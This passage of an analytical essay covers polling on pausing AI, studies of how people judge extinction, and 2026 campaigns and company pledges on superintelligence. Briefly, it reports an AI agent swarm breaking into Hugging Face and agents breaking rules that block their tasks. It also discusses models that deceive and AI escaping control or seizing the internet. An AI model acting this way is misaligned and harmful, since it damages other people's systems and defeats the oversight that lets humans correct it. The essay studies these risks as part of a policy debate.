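| Politico/Public First | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac | Which of four options on the pace of development? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Support for a pause was 20 points lower in Politico's poll, which mentioned the benefits of continuing, than in Data for Progress's, which described a bill. When Quinnipiac let people choose between stopping and slowing down, more chose slowing down. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China and hoped for medical breakthroughs. But in the Reuters poll, 73 per cent said developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23 per cent put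 staying ahead first. Many people evidently want the country to be both careful and first, and pollsters can make either preference look dominant by how they word the question.

The September warnings may not have changed many minds. In February 2026, 63 per cent of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast in an Associated Press and NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. (The sample size and dates are from Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*.) The two polls worded the question slightly differently, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed.

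Worry about AI does not necessarily decide how people vote. In Jain's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but did not put AI on their list. Perhaps they do not believe it firmly enough to act on it, or they may think that nothing they do will make a difference or that the election is about something else. The 86 per cent who told Quinnipiac that they supported independent safety standards, even if these slowed AI down, were backing a policy that would require little sacrifice from most of them.

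### How people judge extinction

Fearing extinction is different from thinking it far worse than any other disaster. Parfit predicted that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills nearly everyone than between that war and one that kills everyone. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They changed the smaller catastrophe to one that kills 80 per cent of people and asked participants to rank the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which of the two differences was greater.

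Parfit's prediction about the public held in a British sample of 1,251. Only 23 per cent of those who answered the second question thought the step from 80 per cent of people dying to everyone dying was greater. The researchers gave other participants altered versions of the story and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows how many thought the last step was greater in each version.

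| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes kill people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophes kill zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophes make people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Participants also read about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The researchers explain the first row by people's sympathy for the victims. Picturing billions of deaths leaves people little attention for what comes afterwards. With zebras or sterilisation, there is less immediate suffering to think about, so more people notice that the species is gone. The sterilisation result is less certain than the others because the increase among Americans was small enough to be due to chance.

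The last two rows can be read in more than one way. The longer text reminded people of the future, but it also told them that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe. Some participants in the first group may have assumed that it couldn't, and so seen little future to lose in the last step. The happy future contained no war, crime or depression. Someone who prefers saving that future to preventing the deaths of 80 per cent of humanity need not make the same choice if the future is like the present, which is roughly what Americans in another part of the study expected.

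Among 196 Oxford students, who saw only the first and last versions, the figures were 37 and 77 per cent. People who work on reducing existential risk consistently thought extinction uniquely bad. They may have reached that view by thinking about it for longer, or taken up the work because they already held it. Participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were also somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit, but intelligent people have often shared mistaken moral views.

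*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in the United States and one in China. In three surveys, 66 to 70 per cent of participants said that extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause this century was 5 per cent among American participants and 15 per cent among Chinese participants.

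When asked about extinction alone, 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another American sample, asked to rank eight goals, placed it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. As in the polls on a pause, support was lower when people had to weigh it against something else they wanted.

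Participants also said how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to be the highest priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. The 10 per cent that AI researchers gave would not meet either threshold. These thresholds are strange if one counts lives, because a 5 per cent chance of losing eight billion people over a century is an expected loss of four million a year, several times the number who die of malaria. Governments may know more about preventing malaria than extinction, but 92 per cent of one sample thought that humanity could reduce extinction risk at least slightly.

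Coleman and colleagues tried to change how highly people prioritise preventing human extinction. In a study of 1,000 Americans, they first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Answering this question lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But when participants then divided limited resources between extinction and ordinary social problems, their preferences barely changed. In a further study, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value did not change people's priorities either. Unlike most defenders of the argument, participants do not seem to set their priorities by multiplying probabilities by stakes.

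### What opinion can show about a moral claim

The 23 per cent figure confirms Parfit's claim about how most people think, but it does not settle whether he was right that extinction would be uniquely bad. Large majorities have been wrong about moral questions before, including slavery.

The experiments make it harder to claim that the further loss is obvious. If people's judgments change when they read a paragraph about the future, a philosopher cannot treat the first judgment as reliable evidence or simply assume that the second is the considered one. Opponents who say that only the deaths matter also have to explain why most people change their judgment when the future described is good enough. Nearly all arguments about the value of humanity's future appeal to intuitions at some point, so it is useful to know which intuitions are widespread and how easily they change.

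Public opinion bears more directly on consent, which matters morally if Häggström is right that nobody may impose a serious risk on humanity without the agreement of a solid majority. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports the results of a Public First survey of more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France. Support for a pause ranged from 45 to 51 per cent. Support for building more powerful systems ranged from 31 to 40 per cent, short of a majority in every country. The six countries are rich democracies with less than a tenth of the world's people, and Public First did not ask respondents what risk of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits.

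## The public record of the call to save the world

Since 2014, people who campaign against superintelligence have presented its prevention as a personal mission, a priority for governments and a matter of survival. Each version requires something different of the audience, so support may vary with the wording, as it does in polls.

### From a mission to bare survival

In January 2014 a programmer named Nate Soares published an essay called *On saving the world* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. He had wanted to save the world since his teens, at first by designing better political systems, but had come to think that AI was more urgent. That spring he joined MIRI, which he later led. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director at the time, had already used the phrase in the title of a list of open research problems, *So You Want to Save the World*.

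A listener who accepts this version has to reconsider her career, like the doctor who treats malaria. That suited a small institute looking for mathematicians, but most people cannot do the research. This version also draws attention to the speaker, and someone who finds him presumptuous may never consider the danger.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement was a single sentence that named no policy and nobody to carry one out. Its key words, "global priority", had been in the title of Bostrom's paper ten years earlier. It compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which showed governments what kind of problem this was. Signing it carried no commitments, which helps to explain how Sam Altman could sign it and go on building more powerful models. In an open letter two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in training the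 most powerful systems, but no leading company had paused.

Politicians quickly took up the milder wording. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech that September, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in *AI going rogue?*. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill that would have required safety tests for the largest models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

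By 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky wanted to narrow the message further. In *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It*, they advise world leaders to leave aside the question of whose values a superintelligence should have, and write that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity except the survival of humanity". Their own answer to the question, "coherent extrapolated volition", is roughly that the AI should look for what all living people would agree on if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. But they think it would be foolish to let arguments about this hold up a ban.

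This message supports an international halt, so accepting it in practice requires more than agreeing that it would be better not to die, which is all it seems to require. A woman with cancer who puts the risk at 2 per cent and hopes that superintelligence will cure her may oppose Soares, even though she wants to survive as much as he does. The message therefore relies on an estimate of the risk, even if unstated. It also barely addresses the fear of a future in which AIs rule and humans live on.

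### September to November 2026

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He hoped the companies would coordinate, and thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. In the longer version of his statement in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he added that many executives speak moderately to the press but admit their fears in private.

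Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Dario Amodei was more guarded. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* quotes him as agreeing with Coxon more than he disagreed. But he also called Anthropic a "most responsible player" and said Coxon had been criticising the whole industry, although Coxon had named two companies, including Anthropic.

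On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which had sharply sped up progress. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by a swarm of agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm with greater capabilities but no worse aims could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

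His plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

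Amodei said he had not supported the pause proposed in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive anyone very well or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause late, and it has the same weakness, since someone has to recognise the right moment and be able to stop.

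Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would protect people from misuse of the models but would do little about Amodei's first worry, what companies do with AI in their own laboratories.

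The two governments that mattered most were hostile. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto describes how President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted much more than pacing. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and require that department's approval to deploy such systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that they unveiled it on 23 September with the support of several employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most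 likely result of the present course.

Under Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that did so. Such severe penalties make the definition of superintelligence important. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, which gives the date of introduction as 3 September, cites a summary saying that the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Bostrom's definition requires a mind far better than people at nearly everything. A prosecutor could argue that some of today's models already meet the bill's standard.

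Sanders and Casar went against the advice to keep other issues separate from survival. In their announcement, which the Orlando Advocate carries in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they warn of extinction and also attack "oligarchs" and Big Tech chief executives. This may please their supporters, but Republicans control Congress and the bill has little chance of passing.

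On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers of protection: controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. None of these layers restricts how quickly a company may make its models more capable. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

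Trump also ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" where it used to say "Artificial Intelligence". A word Bostrom had used for a danger became an official name for the whole technology within a week of a bill to ban it. Trump said at the signing that whoever wins super intelligence wins and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Yudkowsky and Soares had specifically warned leaders against this way of thinking. They compare superintelligence to a suicide button, not a genie in a lamp, because they think nobody who built one would control it.

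Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Eleven days later Amodei announced the company would put off training its next large model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

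### Pledges and acts

Most of what happened that autumn was people announcing what they or others should do. The table lists the main pledges and proposals, along with what had followed by the start of December.

| Pledge or proposal | What followed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI will give outside evaluators employee-like access | Evaluators began work, with less access than the companies had promised |
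| Companies will slow the growth of capabilities | OpenAI halted one model's rollout, and Anthropic postponed one training run |
| Six companies will submit to outside audits | No common auditor or method of testing |
| Congress will ban superintelligence | A bill with long odds |
| The United States will coordinate with China | Steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

The shortfall in the first row is from *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the blogger thezvi, who thinks the companies are doing good things but have found full access expensive and awkward because they have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI's halt came on 28 September, after its researchers raised concerns about a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* identifies the gap in the White House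 accord. If each company picks its own auditor and the auditor picks its own tests, two companies can both pass without meeting the same standard.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest case of a company giving something up. Mathur notes that only a few months often separate the leading American developers, so six weeks is a significant part of a lead. But it is short compared with the year or two that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk, and it does not oblige any rival to wait.

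### Attention to present harms

Many critics think that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Müller and Spielkamp make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but object to expected-value arguments in which even a 1 per cent chance of losing all future generations outweighs any harm to people alive now, including violations of their rights. They argue that this reasoning leaves no way to divide resources between the two concerns, because long-term risk always takes priority.

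In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary gives climate change as her main example. Ord thinks environmental damage is unlikely to cause extinction directly but could lead to political instability that makes other dangers worse. Crary asks why that should make climate change less urgent. People are already dying and losing their homes, and a theory that ranks disasters by whether they kill everyone will treat those losses as relatively minor.

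This is a good objection to the argument that prevention should override other priorities, but it has less force against milder versions. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance does not count future generations, and a government could accept it without taking money from hospitals.

The events of 2026 also make the two concerns look less like rivals. An AI breaking into another company's computers is a present harm that someone should be held accountable for, and it is also evidence about future loss of control. The demands that followed, for independent audits, powers to block unsafe releases and legal liability, might have come from an accountability campaigner. But money and expertise are still limited. Müller and Spielkamp report that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that money can't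 also fund investigations of automated discrimination.

Their best point is that violations of rights can weaken a democracy and make it worse at cooperating with other countries, and countries that cannot cooperate cannot deal with a common danger. They think longtermists neglect these long causal chains because they are hard to model. The weakening of democracies should also worry anyone who hopes an international ban will save humanity, since a ban needs governments that keep their word and citizens who can find out when they don't.

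### Who gains from the warning

Cynics suspect the companies of using the warnings to advertise their products or shut out smaller rivals. Alexander mentions a third suspicion, that talk of extinction takes newspaper coverage away from complaints about plagiarism and water use.

He points to worried researchers who have no company to promote, and to people who risked or gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. LeCun, who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

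Employees' support for Sanders's bill is even harder to explain as marketing, because the bill would let a court dissolve their employers. Müller and Spielkamp observe that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to talk about, since either it never happens or nobody is left to care about profits. But it stops being convenient when someone proposes a ban. Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. One would not expect these ideas for legislation from a company trying to shut out competitors through a single friendly regulator.

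None of this answers Karpf's argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Someone in that position can be sincere and still conclude that the safest pace is one that preserves his lead. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Musk had an interest too, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data-centre capacity. On the same day, however, Altman put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public for at least the rest of the year.

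The remedy for a conflict of interest is to let someone else decide. A judge who owns shares in a company before her steps aside even if she is sure she would be fair. By that standard, embedded evaluators are better than a promise to be careful, and a regulator who can stop a training run is better than evaluators who can only report on it.

### Building the danger in order to control it

Coxon explained why people who fear superintelligence are building it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have never fully taken in the risk, while those at Anthropic understand it well but believe they must build superintelligence first because nobody else will behave responsibly.

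Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his strategy a "Race to the Top" and rejects the idea that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. Under this strategy, a successful and careful company pushes its competitors to copy its good habits. For example, when someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he says, then tend to become much more interested in the practice.

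He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up everyone else. Whether the strategy reduces the risk depends on which effect is larger. Suppose a careless developer working alone would launch a superintelligence with a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a careful rival would cut that risk to 20 per cent. Suppose also that competition between them would bring the launch forward by three years, and that safety work would have removed a tenth of the remaining risk in each of those years. Without the rival, the risk would have fallen to 25 × 0.9³, or about 18 per cent, so the careful company would have slightly increased the risk despite doing everything it set out to do.

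If competition had taken away only one year, the careful company would have helped. No one knows the real figures, and a company that has already joined the race will find the favourable ones easier to believe. As thezvi points out, Amodei himself says a company can get others to adopt better habits without being in first place, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

Amodei also gives three reasons for refusing to stop altogether: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His case depends on the third reason, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters who builds it first. thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic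 had no plan yet makes the question more pressing.

Some of the people persuaded by the argument for prevention founded companies to build superintelligence, though the argument does not imply that anyone should build it. Distrust of one company's intentions was a reason to found the next, and fear of a race seems to have helped start one. Believing that the technology is inevitable makes it easier to decide to build it. The philosopher Émile Torres once thought nothing could stop superintelligence and worked as a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but later rejected both the belief and the movement.

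### Faith and extreme measures

Torres is now one of the movement's fiercest critics. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) argues that dangerous ideologies are driving the effort to build a "Digital God". Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share a hope that technology will turn people into something greater and carry them out into space. A parallel with religion is easy to draw, because a small group predicts a day when a being of enormous power will either save humanity or destroy it.

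People inside the industry make a similar charge against one another, and evidently apply the word "doomerism" to the thinking of anyone more worried than they are. In an essay from early 2026, Amodei criticised doomerism, by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In September he mentioned that critics had accused his own company of it.

A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Astronomers predict occasional asteroid impacts, for example, and the asteroids they find are real. The comparison is still a useful warning about how people come to hold a belief and whether they would give it up. Some of MIRI's predictions can be checked, such as whether agents will break rules that get in the way of their tasks, and the events of 2026 supported MIRI. The warning applies to the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, which cannot be checked in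 advance. Torres does not think the danger is imaginary, and the same article lists the "out-of-control AI race" among the problems that newly elected Democrats should deal with urgently.

A more serious charge is that the argument licenses extreme measures. Crary writes that if a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is a massive moral achievement, it would justify almost any means, including steps that led to the deaths of millions. She grants that not all longtermists contemplate violence, but objects that even those who oppose it have little in their theory to rule it out.

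The problem remains even if trillions of future people are left out of the sum. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop such runs. If an airstrike had a 2 per cent chance of starting a war that killed five billion people, the expected loss would be 100 million lives. The strike would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of an AI killing eight billion people by more than 1.25 percentage points. Someone who thinks extinction is 90 per cent likely without a ban will easily believe that a strike would lower the risk that much.

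Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was describing how states might enforce a treaty, as they might enforce a ban on nuclear weapons, and was not talking about private violence. The difference is important because a government that signs a treaty accepts its penalties, other governments can dispute the evidence, and voters can remove the people who ordered the strike. This defence is much weaker if the data centre belongs to a country that never signed. The 2023 statement, published two months after Yudkowsky's article, put extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. If someone ranks it above nuclear war, much depends on whether their estimate is right.

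The practical safeguard is to hold to some rules whatever the calculation shows, such as rules against killing innocent people or acting alone on a private estimate. A defender of prevention can consistently accept such rules, because thinking that an outcome would be terrible does not commit anyone to using every means of avoiding it. Most of what campaigners and companies proposed in the autumn of 2026 was ordinary politics. Even for the prison terms Sanders proposed, an elected legislature would pass the law and courts would apply it.

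### What one person can carry

Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* popularised the idea of "heroic responsibility". Its hero explains that whatever happens is always your fault, and that telling someone in authority does not relieve you of responsibility. This idea can help people finish what they start, but it also implies that someone who believes everyone may soon die is never entitled to a day off, and that if the world ends it will be because she did not try hard enough.

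Soares, who described his own story as a mission, later wrote a series of essays advising people not to use guilt as motivation. He suggested, among other things, that a person's mood should not depend on the state of the world. If it did, nobody would ever have had the right to be cheerful, and it is not obvious that grim people do better research.

The standard is also mistaken about responsibility. One researcher's effect on the risk is usually tiny, and the catastrophe would not be her fault in any ordinary sense if she worked normal hours. Contractualists would add that the strict duty is to avoid causing the disaster, and that it falls mainly on the people who might cause it. Coxon had a share of that duty because he trained the models. He advised others in his position to imagine starting to train a superintelligence whose mind they did not understand. That is fair to ask of the few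 thousand people who might do it.

### Assumptions that usually go unstated

Bareis and colleagues, at Karlsruhe and Fribourg, studied what writers assume when they describe AI escaping human control. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases for work on AI and existential risk. They found 188 different publications, dropped those that mentioned the subject only in passing, and ended with 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

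Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, often starting from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. Bareis and colleagues think this comparison sets up a contest, so that a more capable machine looks like a rival from the start. In other papers, the danger depends on machines becoming self-aware. One predicts that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality, and another divides history into the periods before and after machines become self-conscious. Few of the papers consider who owns the machines, what infrastructure they run on, or what people and governments would do in the meantime.

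The best arguments for the danger do not need most of these assumptions. MIRI's reasoning about obstacles applies to a system that feels nothing, just as Stockfish can win without wanting to. Bareis and colleagues' account differs from these arguments partly because of the papers they chose. They note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, but they included only peer-reviewed work, which many of the leading proponents do not publish. Their search also came almost two years before the break-in at Hugging Face. In places they group together people with very different views. For example, they list Marc Andreessen among those who helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, though he is well known for dismissing it.

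Their point about infrastructure is harder to answer. An AI needs chips, electricity and people to repair things, which companies choose to provide. An account that goes straight from "more intelligent than us" to "in control of us" leaves out every decision by which people might hand over that control or refuse to. Most of the opportunities for prevention are in those decisions.

### Resilience first

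In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan proposed putting institutional reform and resilience first instead. A resilient society can absorb an attack or accident and recover from it, whatever the cause.

People can support resilience without agreeing about the probability of extinction, an advantage few other proposals share. Software that is hard to break into and hospitals that can cope with a new disease are worth having whether the risk is 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, and whether the attacker is a criminal, a terrorist or an AI acting on its own. Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package would go towards such measures, which would also help against the swarm of hacking agents that Amodei fears.

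MIRI would say that people cannot harden their defences against something far cleverer than they are. That may be right if superintelligence arrives suddenly. But if it arrives over a decade and at each stage needs people to give it access to factories, banks and weapons, institutions that can refuse are a form of oversight, and possibly the most important one. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how suddenly AI could gain power without human help. A government that cannot settle that question can still reform its institutions while it negotiates over a halt, although both tasks may need the same officials and experts.

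### What a campaign's history is evidence of

The appeals with the least demanding wording attracted the most powerful supporters. Altman signed a sentence about priorities, and six executives signed an accord with no penalties, but a bill with penalties attracted only a handful of their employees. Trump adopted the word "superintelligence" but dropped the warning, so campaigners who stress how powerful the technology will be can expect some listeners to take this as a reason to get it first.

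The same history is poor evidence about whether superintelligence would kill anyone. Coxon's resignation makes it very likely that he meant what he said, and he had seen more of the technology than most people have. His opinion is still one more expert judgement, with the usual weaknesses. The fact that companies keep building doesn't show that the danger is small, just as the many doctors who smoked after reading the research on lung cancer didn't show that smoking was safe.
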